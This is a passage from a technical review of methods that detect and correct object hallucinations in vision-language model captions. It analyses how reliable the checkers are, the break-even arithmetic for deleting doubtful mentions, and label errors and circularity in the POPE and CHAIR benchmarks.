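The frame captions give some reason to doubt this result, because one described "a woman and a child in a kitchen with a table" and none placed a table in the hospital. The table may well be real, but the language model could have put it in the wrong room. An object detector confirms only that an object is present, so a reviser that has to fit the object into a sentence may invent its relation to the rest of the scene.

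Das Adhikary and colleagues asked 110 people to rate captions of 100 videos, on a scale of 1 to 5, for how completely each caption covered the video and how much wrong or hallucinated information it contained. The table compares three versions of ProCap's output with captions by mPLUG-2, an existing video captioning model.

| Version | Completeness | Wrong information |
|---|---|---|
| Short caption, written in one pass | +48% | −35% |
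| Long caption, written in one pass | +48% | −45% |
| Caption refined in rounds | +37% | −30% |

All three versions were better than mPLUG-2's captions, but refining the caption in rounds worked less well than writing it in one pass. Das Adhikary and colleagues suggest that refinement trades some coverage for a more concise caption. That doesn't explain why the one-pass caption limited to 12 words did better on both ratings. The one-pass versions also receive the list of prominent objects, so the results are evidence only against adding objects gradually.

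ProCap's automatic measures can't settle the question. Its "temporal inconsistency" measure counts the significant objects a caption leaves out, so it again measures omissions rather than hallucinations. A caption could mention every significant object and ten imaginary ones and still get a perfect score.

### A critic for the rewrite

A second model can review the new caption before anyone reads it. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) uses this kind of review to prepare training data. It starts with 8,386 pairs of answers about images, where one answer in each pair is supposed to be better. Two VLMs review each pair. If neither approves, a third model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, rewrites the supposedly better answer, and GPT-4.1-mini checks whether the rewrite is good enough to use.

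The critic checks for more than the original error. To approve a rewrite, it must find that the new answer:

- clearly matches the image better than the rejected answer;
- reduces the hallucination that was identified;
- keeps the essential correct content;
- does not introduce an important new hallucination.

This would catch several of the problems above that a limit on edit length cannot, such as a deleted chair or a wrong replacement.

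The critic, GPT-4.1-mini, approved 244 of 473 repairs, or 52%. When Alqahtani and colleagues added two worked examples to the reviewers' prompts, it approved 746 of 1,063, or 70%. The examples changed both which answers needed repair and how strictly the critic judged them, so the higher rate doesn't mean the repairs were better. The researchers warn that the critic's approval is not ground truth, and they didn't have people check its decisions.

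Approving more repairs did not produce a better final model. Before this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a CHAIRs of 53.0% on Object HalBench, a test of hallucination in descriptions. Training on the first version's data lowered this to 36.0%, and training on the data with more approved repairs lowered it to 40.3%. The two datasets also differed in other ways, so the extra repairs may not have caused the worse result.

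When a repair fails the review, Alqahtani and colleagues can leave it out of the training data, but a caption corrector still has to return a caption. RelCheck returns the original, which keeps an error the system has already found. Deleting the rejected mention is safer if the checker is reliable. If the check is inconclusive, the system can mark the mention as doubtful and let the reader decide.

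## Errors inherited from the checking models

The four generators that Woodpecker was built to correct differed widely on POPE before correction but gave almost the same answers afterwards. Yin and colleagues used 50 images with six questions each in every version of the benchmark. The table shows results for the random version, and its last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

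| Generator | Accuracy | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 86.00% → 87.67% | 84.00% → 78.67% | 12% → 3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.67% → 85.33% | 34.67% → 77.33% | 25% → 7% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62.00% → 86.33% | 94.67% → 78.00% | 71% → 5% |
| Otter | 72.33% → 86.67% | 91.33% → 78.67% | 47% → 5% |

The gap in accuracy between the best and worst generators shrank from 31 points to about two. MiniGPT-4 recognised far more of the objects that were present than before, and the other three recognised fewer, so all four ended up between 77% and 79% accuracy. LLaVA, the best generator to start with, gained only five questions out of 300, because it gave 13 fewer wrong "yes" answers but also eight fewer right ones.

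Patil and colleagues' rerun makes it fairly clear that the 77% to 79% recall comes mainly from Grounding DINO. In their test, the Woodpecker-style baseline lowered LLaVA v1's recall from 98.2% to 79.2%. The drop was the same in all three versions of POPE, as expected if the versions share their questions about present objects. The baseline corrected a different generator and used GPT-5.4-mini in place of GPT-3.5 and BLIP-2, yet its recall was almost the same as Woodpecker's in 2023. The two systems mainly share Grounding DINO. When Grounding DINO finds no spoon, the reviser receives the claim "There is no spoon" and usually follows it, whatever the generator wrote. A POPE score after correction therefore reflects the object detector more than the generator.

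LLaVA-1.5-7B recognises about 90% of POPE's present objects by itself, so the missing 21% cannot all be objects that nobody could see in the photographs. SSAV, which uses OWL-ViT, reduced this recognition rate to about 80%. In both cases the checker rejected correct answers from the generator.

### When deletion does more harm than good

Suppose a system deletes every mention that its checker rejects. Let $h$ be the share of mentions that are hallucinated, $c$ the confirmation rate and $f$ the false confirmation rate. Of all the original mentions, a share $hf$ are hallucinations that stay in the caption and a share $(1-h)c$ are real objects that stay. The hallucinated share of the corrected caption is therefore

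$$h' = \frac{hf}{hf + (1-h)c}$$

The same result is simpler in terms of odds:

$$\frac{h'}{1-h'} = \frac{h}{1-h} \times \frac{f}{c}$$

The hallucinated share falls whenever the checker accepts hallucinated objects at a lower rate ($f$) than real ones ($c$). A lower CHAIRi is therefore weak evidence that a checker is good.

A stricter test is whether deletion removes more hallucinated mentions than real ones:

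$$h(1-f) > (1-h)(1-c)$$

If 14% of object mentions are hallucinated, about the rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a checker that flags 80% of hallucinated objects ($c$ = 0.80) and 20% of real ones ($f$ = 0.20) would delete 11.2 hallucinated mentions and 17.2 real ones per 100. CHAIRi, the hallucinated share of mentions, would fall from 14% to 3.9% even though most of the deletions were mistakes. For correct deletions to outnumber mistaken ones at the same $c$, the checker would have to accept more than 87% of the real objects.

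These rates are illustrative, but they are close to what Woodpecker and RelCheck achieve on POPE's adversarial questions.

#### Better generators need better checkers

The break-even point rises as generators improve, because their captions contain fewer hallucinations to remove and more real objects that could be removed by mistake. In the table, $f$ is fixed at 0.20 and $h$ varies.

| Captions | Hallucinated share of mentions | Confirmation rate needed to break even |
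|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.6% | 92.5% |
| Aerial captions in LID | 7.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (rough estimate) | 3% | 97.5% |

Most papers still test older generators, so the last row is partly guesswork. Subtracting CHAIR's extraction errors from Wang and Lai's figures leaves 422 hallucinations for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 313 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a 2025 model. Qwen3-VL-8B's captions are more than three times as long. If the number of objects they mention grows in proportion, its hallucination rate is about a quarter of LLaVA-1.5-7B's, or between 3% and 4%. If the longer captions mostly add colours and other details instead of objects, the rate is higher.

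If $h$ were 3% and the checker were the same, deletion would remove 2.4 hallucinated mentions and 19.4 real ones per 100 mentions, so about nine in ten deletions would be wrong.

The break-even rate also depends on how mentions are counted. Ren and colleagues found 373 hallucinations among 1,531 object claims by LLaVA-1.5-7B, or 24%, but the model's CHAIRi in the same experiment was 13.8%. CHAIRi is probably lower because it counts every repetition, and captions repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones. At 24%, the checker in the example would break even at a confirmation rate of about 75%. A system that makes one decision per object should use the higher share.

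Objects in captions are probably easier to confirm than POPE's, which include small things in the background. MME's existence questions give a rough idea of the difference. After Woodpecker's correction, mPLUG-Owl answered all 60 of them correctly, including the 30 about present objects, while its recall on POPE was about 80%. If the checker confirmed 95% of real mentions, deletion would remove 11.2 hallucinated and 4.3 real mentions per 100 from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, which is worthwhile. In captions where only 3% of mentions are hallucinated, it would remove 2.4 hallucinated and 4.9 real mentions per 100, which is still a net loss.

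All of this treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. If a false mention does $w$ times as much harm as a missing one, deletion is worthwhile when

$$w\,h(1-f) > (1-h)(1-c)$$

For the original checker, $w$ must exceed about 1.5 when 14% of mentions are hallucinated, and about 8 when 3% are. Someone relying on a caption to find the right medicine might well accept a factor of 8, but someone who wants a full description of a holiday photograph would not.

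### What the checkers miss

The confirmation rate and the false confirmation rate are averages, and both can be much worse for some kinds of object and image.

#### Objects that are absent but plausible

Checkers are more likely to confirm an absent object when it fits the scene. Patil and colleagues' baseline wrongly answered "yes" to about 5% of questions about absent objects with random sampling, 12% with popular sampling and 18% with adversarial sampling. The adversarial figure is the most relevant to captions.

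However, some of the answers marked wrong are probably correct. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) examined 137 POPE questions where the VLM PaliGemma answered "yes" and the official answer was "no". The object was visible in 25.5% of the images, and another 22.6% were too ambiguous to decide. Plausible objects are also the most likely to be in the photograph without a label, so the difference between random and adversarial sampling may be partly an artefact of missing labels.

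*Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026) tests a related task, in which a robot searches its stored images for a named object. When a language model searched only the captions of those images, it correctly reported an absent object as absent in 9% of cases. Running SAM 3 on every image raised this to 68%, and running it only on the images retrieved as most relevant raised it to 78%. Searching fewer images helps because each one is another chance for a false detection. A caption checker searches only one image, so it should do better than 78%, but a long caption gives it many objects to search for.

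Object detectors can improve on the usual benchmarks and still make many false detections. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) breaks down the errors of object detectors on COCO and finds that most types become rarer as overall performance improves, but false detections in the background, caused by things outside the annotated categories, remain common. This matters for caption checking because a hallucinated object has no correct box, so every box the detector returns for it is a false detection.

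#### Small and hidden objects

SSAV is known to struggle with small and partly hidden objects. The difference between Woodpecker's results on MME and POPE suggests the same problem, although neither benchmark separates results by object size.

VQA models are not clearly better at confirming real objects. Augustin and colleagues asked nine VLMs whether an object was present in images from COCO, Objects365 and ImageNet that did contain it. The models answered "yes" for between 77% and 87% of the images. At these rates, a VQA checker would be expected to reject one or two of the seven real objects in the invented caption.

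#### Rare categories and fine distinctions

The LVIS dataset has a much larger vocabulary than COCO and tests detectors on less common objects. Carion and colleagues report an average precision of 48.8 for SAM 3's masks on LVIS, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system. Average precision here depends on both finding an object and outlining it, so these scores don't give the false removal rate for rare objects.

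An object detector's text encoder may have no useful representation for a very specific name. *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025) gives the example of a packaged snack called "Dried Fruit Liuliumei Green". Replacing the name with a description of the packaging causes a different problem, because the object detectors in the study match single words instead of the whole description. A description that mentions a green plastic bag and small text can return boxes for several things that match only one of those words. For the same reason, a search for "folded white napkin" might return a white plate, and a pipeline that used only the score would confirm the napkin.

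VLMs handle whole descriptions better but still miss many wrong details. In Guo and colleagues' test, GPT-4o accepted about 46% of the incorrect descriptions. Basak and colleagues found that even their fine-tuned hallucination detector often made errors on fountains, dump trucks and fire trucks, which vary a lot in appearance or look like other vehicles from above.

#### Unusual images

Checkers also get worse on images unlike the ones they were trained on. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning did only slightly better on aerial photographs than a program that never reports an error. Augustin and colleagues found stranger failures in ordinary web images, where one version of LLaVA-NeXT detected a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs, orange leaves, bare feet and a park bench. Such mistakes would be hard to predict from which objects usually appear together in photographs.

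#### Ambiguous and badly worded queries

A noun taken out of its caption may be ambiguous. Carion and colleagues note that "mouse" can mean an animal or a computer accessory, and that "mirror" may or may not include the frame. If a caption says that a mouse lies beside a keyboard, a pipeline that passes only "mouse" to the object detector discards the context that shows which meaning is intended.

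The query wording also has to suit the model. *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) reports that SAM 3 found nothing in any tested image when the query began with "a photo of a", although it worked with the bare name. This is probably because SAM 3 was trained only on short noun phrases. One of SSAV's four queries has almost exactly this form, and two others are similar. Replacing OWL-ViT with SAM 3 in SSAV without changing the queries could therefore make most of them return nothing, which would lower the scores of real objects as well as hallucinated ones.

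### Whether the generator and the checker make the same mistakes

A separate checker is most useful if it fails on different images from the generator. Ren and colleagues describe OWL-ViT as an independent visual model, and it is independent in that it doesn't read LLaVA's internal signals. But LLaVA takes its image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with their captions, and OWL-ViT builds on encoders trained in the same way. If that training never taught the encoders to tell a fork from a spoon at low resolution, both models might confuse the two utensils.

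The rates measured on POPE would then be misleading. POPE selects absent objects without regard to which ones a particular generator tends to hallucinate, whereas every hallucinated object in a caption is one that a VLM has already reported as present. The relevant false confirmation rate is the share of these hallucinated objects that the checker accepts.

#### Images that fool one VLM

Augustin and colleagues built DASH to search for systematic hallucinations, meaning groups of similar images in which a VLM sees the same absent object. The search has four steps:

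1. For each of 380 objects, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might make a VLM report the object although it isn't there. In a second version, an image generator turns these descriptions into pictures and adjusts them until they fool the VLM.
2. DASH retrieves real web photographs similar to each description or picture. It keeps a photograph only if the VLM answers "yes" to "Can you see the object in this image?" and OWLv2, the successor to OWL-ViT, gives the object a score below 0.1.
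3. It then looks for photographs similar to the ones it kept, to check that the mistake is not a one-off.
4. Finally, it groups the results into clusters of similar images.

The second version adjusts the picture to minimise

$$L = -\log p_{\text{VLM}}(\text{"Yes"}) - \log\big(1 - p_{\text{det}}(\text{object})\big)$$

The first term is small when the VLM assigns a high probability to the object being present, and the second is small when the object detector assigns a low one. Without the second term, the easiest way to get a "yes" from the VLM would be to generate an image that contains the object.

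DASH found more than 950,000 images in about 19,000 clusters for three VLMs. Some of the associations are easy to understand, such as a cello in a picture of sheet music or a water cannon on a fireboat, but others, such as a leopard in a picture of beads, are not.

The researchers then showed these images to other VLMs. The table gives the results for six of them, with the average share of images that also fooled them. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how common hallucinations would have to be for deletion to remove more hallucinated objects than real ones.

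| VLM used as a checker | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" on images that fooled another VLM | Break-even hallucinated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic with CLIP | 83% | 60% | 30% |
| Prismatic with SigLIP | 77% | 43% | 29% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 87% | 56% | 23% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama) | 81% | 31% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2-VL | 80% | 11% | 18% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 85% | 18% | 15% |

VLMs therefore share many mistakes, but how many varies widely by model. Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL rejected most of the hallucinations that other models accepted, while Prismatic with CLIP accepted more than half. Size made little difference, with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL accepting 19% of the images and the 72-billion-parameter version 18%.

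Even the best checkers in the table would remove slightly more real objects than hallucinated ones from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, where about 14% of object mentions are hallucinated. This estimate is rough, because DASH searched specifically for images that cause mistakes, and the examples of objects that were present came from other datasets.

#### Whether the encoder is to blame

The two Prismatic models use the same language model but different image encoders, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of the encoder's effect. The version with CLIP accepted 60% of the images, and the version with SigLIP accepted 43%. At first sight, this supports the worry about shared encoders, because two of the three VLMs that DASH searched with also use CLIP.

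But the third, PaliGemma, uses SigLIP, and the images that fooled it still fooled the CLIP version of Prismatic more often than the SigLIP version. The CLIP version wrongly accepted the object in 49% to 60% of them, and the SigLIP version in 34% to 44%. The gap was about 15 points, compared with 16 to 21 points on images that had fooled a CLIP-based model, so sharing an encoder seems to have made the same mistakes more likely by a few points at most. The CLIP version was easier to fool in both cases, but it also answered "yes" more often when the object was present, so part of the difference may be a general tendency to say "yes".

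DASH also provides some direct evidence that a CLIP-style object detector can avoid a CLIP-based VLM's mistakes. In more than 600,000 of its images, a version of LLaVA-NeXT reported an absent object that OWLv2 did not detect. But DASH discarded every image in which OWLv2 also detected the absent object, so the number of mistakes the two models share is unknown. A proper test would run an object detector on the hallucinated objects in a generator's captions and on other, equally plausible absent objects, then compare how often the detector falsely confirms each group.

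A checker can make the same mistakes as a generator even when the two have no components in common. Grounding DINO makes most of its false confirmations on POPE's adversarial questions, which ask about the kind of object that generators tend to hallucinate. Wrong labels may explain some of this, but similar training photographs and real visual resemblance probably matter too. The spatial half of SSAV's score also performs poorly on the adversarial questions, separating present from absent objects with a ROC-AUC of only 63.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

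#### How misleading an easy benchmark can be

Augustin and colleagues turned the hardest images into a benchmark called DASH-B. It contains 1,341 images in which both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL wrongly reported an object, and two people confirmed that the object was absent from each image. The researchers tested four VLMs that had not been used to select the images. The table shows how often each VLM correctly answered "no" when asked about an absent object.

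| VLM | POPE | DASH-B |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (3B) | 97.3% | 40.9% |
| Ovis2 (8B) | 94.9% | 44.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.8% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.7% (of valid answers) | 76.7% |

PaliGemma 2's POPE result suggests that it would have a false confirmation rate of about 3% as a checker, but the rate was 59% on images that had already fooled two other VLMs. The rate for ordinary captions should lie between these, since most hallucinations have fooled only one model. Developers could measure it by labelling a few hundred hallucinated mentions from their own generator and counting how many the checker accepts.

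Rewording the question is unlikely to help much with these errors. Augustin and colleagues tried 11 wordings on the images DASH had found, and the two versions of LLaVA-NeXT still answered "yes" about 80% of the time on average. PaliGemma's answers varied more, and "Is the object in the image?" lowered its rate of "yes" answers to 31%, probably because its training included similar questions. A pipeline that repeats a question and takes the majority answer would therefore remove occasional errors but leave most systematic ones.

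### Adding a second checker

The usual response to an unreliable checking model is to add a second one. RelCheck does this on a small scale by using a scene graph, which can include objects that Grounding DINO missed. Patil and colleagues argue that an object in a scene-graph triple is almost certainly in the image, and they credit this extra evidence for RelCheck's lead over the baseline on POPE.

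RelCheck beat the baseline by 0.6, 1.4 and 1.0 points of accuracy in the three versions, or three, seven and five questions out of 500. Nearly all of this lead came from rejecting more absent objects. RelCheck recognised 199 of the 250 present objects and the baseline 198, so the second source recovered only one of the objects that the baseline had missed. RelCheck also used a stronger reviser, which may account for some of the difference.

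A second checker helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. The earlier example assumed that the object detector's and VQA model's errors were independent. Suppose instead that the VQA model accepts half of the hallucinations that the detector accepts, and rejects 40% of the real objects that the detector rejects. The table applies both assumptions to 1,000 mentions, of which 138 are hallucinated.

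| Rule | Real objects removed (independent → shared errors) | Hallucinations kept (independent → shared errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only if both accept | 203 → 164 | 8 → 21 |
| Remove only if both reject | 13 → 52 | 61 → 48 |

The VQA model alone would make 114 errors. Removing a mention only if both checkers reject it would reduce this to 74 if their errors were independent, but only to 100 if they shared errors. Shared errors would also make the strict rule keep more than twice as many hallucinations as it would with independent errors. These numbers are invented, but shared errors generally weaken both rules because each depends on one checker catching what the other misses.

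Adding another component can make results worse. In the robot search experiment, false detections of absent objects fell to about 8% when SAM 3 alone checked images retrieved by their captions, but were about 22% in a version that also used a language model.

DASH offers better evidence for combining a VLM with an object detector. To test its filter, Augustin and colleagues examined ten images for each of the 380 objects, all of which had received a "yes" from PaliGemma and an object score below 0.1 from OWLv2. Only 5.2% of the images contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous, so OWLv2 was clearly right in 87%. A detector that rejects objects only at such low scores can evidently overrule a VLM with some reliability. But the images came from a search for hallucinations, and most lacked the object to begin with. In ordinary captions, where most of the objects mentioned are present, a larger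 share of the rejections would be wrong.

### Using the generator's own confidence

Woodpecker's reviser generally follows the object detector even if the generator was certain and the object detector was barely below its threshold. SSAV's method for yes-or-no questions weighs the two against each other by adding the external evidence to the generator's preference for "yes". Ren and colleagues obtained these accuracies on adversarial POPE questions, averaged over three datasets:

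| Generator | Uncorrected | With SSAV |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.91% | 83.08% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 67.80% | 80.78% |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 64.76% | 77.18% |

With SSAV, the generators remain about six points apart, whereas Woodpecker left its four within about two points of each other on adversarial questions. This suggests that SSAV preserves more of a good generator's accuracy. It still lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on random questions, where the generator needed little correction.

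A low strength seems to give the best trade-off between rejecting absent objects and keeping present ones. The published scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA's adversarial questions imply that a strength of 1 lowered "yes" answers by nine points for absent objects and three for present ones. Raising the strength to 2 lowered them by a further seven and four points, respectively. Overall accuracy was highest at 2, but a lower strength would probably suit captions better, because a smaller share of the objects in captions are absent than in these questions.

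SSAV's caption version applies one threshold to every mention and ignores the generator's probabilities, which would be useful when, for example, the generator gave "spoon" a very high probability and "fork" a much lower one. MetaToken and HaloProbe use these probabilities but have no separate vision model. A natural next step would be to combine the two approaches, for example by requiring stronger evidence from the object detector before deleting a mention with a high probability. This would work only with generators that expose their probabilities, and it would protect high-probability hallucinations as well as high-probability correct mentions.

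### Leaving doubtful mentions undecided

A checker can also abstain, neither confirming nor rejecting a mention. Even people need this option. In Augustin and colleagues' labelling, a close-up of a flat surface could show a coffee table or a dessert table, and it would be impossible to tell which from the image.

The simplest method uses two thresholds. The system deletes mentions with very low scores, keeps those with high scores and marks the rest as doubtful. Suppose this splits the rejections of the earlier checker, with $c$ = 0.80 and $f$ = 0.20, so that 40% of hallucinated mentions and 2% of real ones fall below the lower threshold. Another 40% and 18% fall between the two. For every 100 mentions in captions like LLaVA-1.5-7B's:

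| Outcome | Hallucinated mentions | Real mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Marked as doubtful | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| Kept without a mark | 2.8 | 68.8 |

Most deletions are now correct, and a reader can still see the real objects that the single threshold would have removed. However, a fifth of the caption's mentions carry a warning, and nearly three-quarters of those warnings are about real objects, so readers may learn to ignore them. If 3% of mentions were hallucinated, even the cautious deletions would remove 1.9 real mentions for every 1.2 hallucinated ones, so it might be better to mark doubtful objects and delete nothing.

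Basak and colleagues recommend something similar for drone images, where the system would flag uncertain content for an operator instead of discarding it. The system could choose what to flag using the probability that their hallucination detector assigns to each word it lists. They did not test whether operators make better decisions with the flags.

A checking model that declines to answer some questions can still be unreliable on the rest. In the DASH study, GPT-4o-mini gave valid answers for only 77.5% of the POPE images, and its accuracy on absent objects was still lower than that of the other three models. Abstention is useful only if the checker is unsure when it is likely to be wrong, but models are often confident in their systematic hallucinations.

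### Training the checker on its mistakes

If a checker makes the same mistake on many similar images, those images can serve as training data. Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on 200 misleading images per object, with "No" as the correct answer, and 400 images per object that contained it. The images containing the object keep the model from learning to answer "No" to everything.

Accuracy on DASH-B rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, and the model improved on both absent and present objects. On AMBER's existence questions, accuracy rose from 93.2% to 95.4%. POPE accuracy fell slightly, from 87.2% to 86.4%, and captioning and general question answering also became a little worse. The decline in captioning matters less for a model used only as a checker than for a generator, because a checker doesn't need to write good captions.

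The fine-tuned model still got almost a third of DASH-B wrong. DASH also can't find mistakes that occur in only a few web images or that OWLv2 makes too, so a checker trained on its results would learn little about the objects that both kinds of model wrongly detect.

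## Testing whether the corrected caption is better

A caption's CHAIR score can fall while the caption gets worse, although a lower score is the usual evidence that a correction system works. In the made-up example caption of the man at the table, if a system removes the hallucinated handbag and the real spoon but keeps the hallucinated fork, CHAIRi falls from 2/8 to 1/6.

The table compares this correction with other versions of the caption. The photograph is assumed to contain eight objects from CHAIR's categories: the six that the caption names correctly, plus a bottle and a potted plant that it leaves out.

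| Version | Words | CHAIRi | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original caption | 25 | 2/8 = 25% | 6/8 = 75% |
| Spoon and handbag removed, fork kept | 21 | 1/6 = 17% | 5/8 = 63% |
| Fork and handbag removed | 21 | 0/6 = 0% | 6/8 = 75% |
| "A man sits at a table." | 6 | 0/2 = 0% | 2/8 = 25% |
| Original plus a sentence that repeats real objects | 39 | 2/12 = 17% | 6/8 = 75% |

The six-word caption gets a perfect CHAIRi score because it describes almost nothing. The last version adds "The man is looking at the sandwich, and the cup is near the man." The added sentence corrects no errors, but its four mentions of real objects lower CHAIRi as much as the bad correction does. Wu and colleagues point out this weakness in *Rethinking Visual Neglect* and report how much each method makes a generator repeat itself.

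Papers therefore need to report coverage and caption length alongside CHAIR. Length shows when a caption is very short or padded. Only coverage shows that the spoon is missing, because the good and bad corrections are equally long. Wu and colleagues found a real case of lost coverage when they tested PAI, which makes a generator attend more to the image, on the VLM Shikra. PAI reduced hallucination more than their own method did, but coverage fell from 51.4% to 33.5%.

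Coverage is also an incomplete measure, because it would stay the same if the reviser deleted the spoon and added the bottle. A careful test therefore has to track individual mentions as well.

### Deleting objects at random

A system that deletes many objects will remove some hallucinations by luck. Ren and colleagues measured this for SSAV, their system that checks objects with four differently worded queries. They took LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 500 images and deleted as many object claims as SSAV had, using the same editing rules, but chose the claims at random.

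| Captions | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 49.40% | 13.82% |
| Random deletion | 43.40% | 12.49% |
| SSAV | 32.80% | 8.22% |

Random deletion achieved 36% of SSAV's reduction in CHAIRs and 24% of its reduction in CHAIRi. The rest of the improvement comes from SSAV's choice of objects.

Random deletion lowers CHAIRs because a caption with one hallucinated object no longer contains a hallucination if that object happens to be deleted. CHAIRi should hardly change, since random deletion removes real and hallucinated mentions in proportion. It probably fell a little because the control chose among distinct objects, about 24% of which were hallucinated, while CHAIRi counts repeated mentions and started at 13.8%. If about 24% of the deleted objects were hallucinated, about 350 of the 464 random deletions would have removed real objects, which neither CHAIR score measures.

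Coverage would show whether correction also removes real objects, but Ren and colleagues report only CHAIR when they compare the corrected captions with uncorrected and randomly edited ones. Later in the paper, they report that captions corrected by SSAV cover 75.69% of the real objects. SSAV rejected at least 91 of the 1,158 real objects in the captions. If all of those were removed, coverage was at least 82% before correction, and SSAV lowered it by at least six points.

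The coverage figures, which range from 74.86% to 76.01%, are more useful for comparing versions of SSAV. Every version in these tests rejects exactly 464 claims, so none can lower CHAIR by deleting more. Combining SSAV's two scores with an ordinary average gave a CHAIRs of 34.40% and coverage of 74.86%. Using the geometric mean instead improved both, to 32.80% and 75.69%, so it must have led to better choices of which objects to delete.

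Ren and colleagues also tested whether SSAV's spatial score depends on the correct image. When they shuffled the scores among the adversarial POPE questions in each dataset, the ROC-AUC fell from 63.3% to 50.4%, about the same as guessing. Developers could run a similar test on hallucination detectors that may rely too much on the text, by pairing each caption with the wrong photograph and checking whether the verdicts change.

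### Errors in the labels

CHAIR and POPE both depend on COCO's hand-made labels, some of which are wrong. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) measured the label errors for POPE's 500 COCO images. Two people re-examined every image and agreed on whether each object was visible, not visible or ambiguous.

| POPE's label | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present (all versions) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
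| Absent (random) | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Absent (popular) | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Absent (adversarial) | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Most wrong "present" labels come from mistaking one object for a similar one. COCO's annotators labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. Wrong "absent" labels mostly involve things that are easy to miss, such as people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player, or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

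Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and tested 17 VLMs on both versions. The table shows results for five of the models, averaged over random, popular and adversarial questions.

| VLM | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) | 93.5% → 99.0% |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0% (2nd) | 94.1% (3rd) | 86.0% → 94.6% |
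| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) | 86.3% → 95.3% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) | 83.1% → 93.4% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) | 79.7% → 90.1% |

InternVL2.5-26B answers "yes" more often than the other four models, so it gained the most from labels that wrongly list objects as present. With the corrected labels, some of those answers count as hallucinations, and its wrong "yes" answers on random questions rose from 60 to 111. Models that answer "yes" less often moved up in the ranking.

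This matters for correction systems because they also make a generator more cautious. Woodpecker and RelCheck left their generators with a recall of 77% to 80% on random POPE questions, which suggests they reject about a fifth of real objects. But a person who answered "yes" only when the object was clearly visible would score about 77% on the full benchmark. PaliGemma2-3B has a similar recall on POPE, and its recall rises to 90% on RePOPE.

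If Grounding DINO's misses follow the same pattern, its real confirmation rate is closer to 90% than to 80%. At the 20% false confirmation rate used earlier, deletion would then pass the break-even point for LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, but still not for Qwen2-VL-7B's. Correction would probably still lose some real objects, because the generators' recall also rises with the new labels, for example from 87.9% to 94.5% for LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna.

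Missing labels have the opposite effect on CHAIR and can make a correction system look better than it is. If a generator mentions a person behind glass whom nobody labelled or described, CHAIR counts a hallucination, and a checker that overlooks the person and removes the mention improves the score. Such cases could account for a large part of the remaining errors in good models. InternVL2.5-78B gave only 112 wrong "yes" answers to the 1,500 adversarial questions about "absent" objects, and about 143 of those 1,500 questions have a wrong or ambiguous label.

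In *SpecLook*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small recent VLM, on POPE. Its accuracy on the adversarial questions was 87.6%, so 12.4% of its answers counted as wrong. Neuhaus and Hein found that about 16% of the adversarial questions have a wrong or ambiguous label. A difference of a point or two between correction systems on POPE is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### When the checker and the metric share a list

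Even with perfect labels, the test would have a circularity problem. SSAV finds the objects in a caption using a fixed list of categories and synonyms for each task. In a test with CHAIR, the list presumably covers COCO's 80 categories, so SSAV checks the same kinds of object that CHAIR counts.

Suppose a caption contains a hallucinated fork, handbag, lamp and menu, but only the fork and the handbag are on the list. A system that removes those two gets a CHAIRi of zero, although the lamp and the menu are still in the caption. Ren and colleagues note that users can replace the list, but the published scores don't show how well SSAV would work with a longer one.

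Shared training data can cause the same problem. MetaToken and HaloProbe, for example, are trained on CHAIR's labels, including the wrong ones. An object detector trained on COCO could similarly learn to label scooters as motorcycles.

One remedy is to have people label every object in a sample of captions, including objects outside the system's vocabulary. Another is to test on images and labels from a different source. Verifier-Guided Decoding did this with NoCaps, where the classifier helped less than it did on COCO.

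### Model judges and human judges

Checking a caption against a list of objects doesn't measure how well it reads or whether it describes the scene as a whole, so some researchers ask a VLM or a person to rate the caption. Yin and colleagues used Woodpecker to correct answers to ten requests for an image description, then used GPT-4V to rate the results. They gave GPT-4V the image with the original and corrected answers, and it scored each answer out of ten for accuracy and for "detailedness".

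| Generator | Accuracy | Detailedness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.1 → 7.8 | 7.1 → 8.6 |
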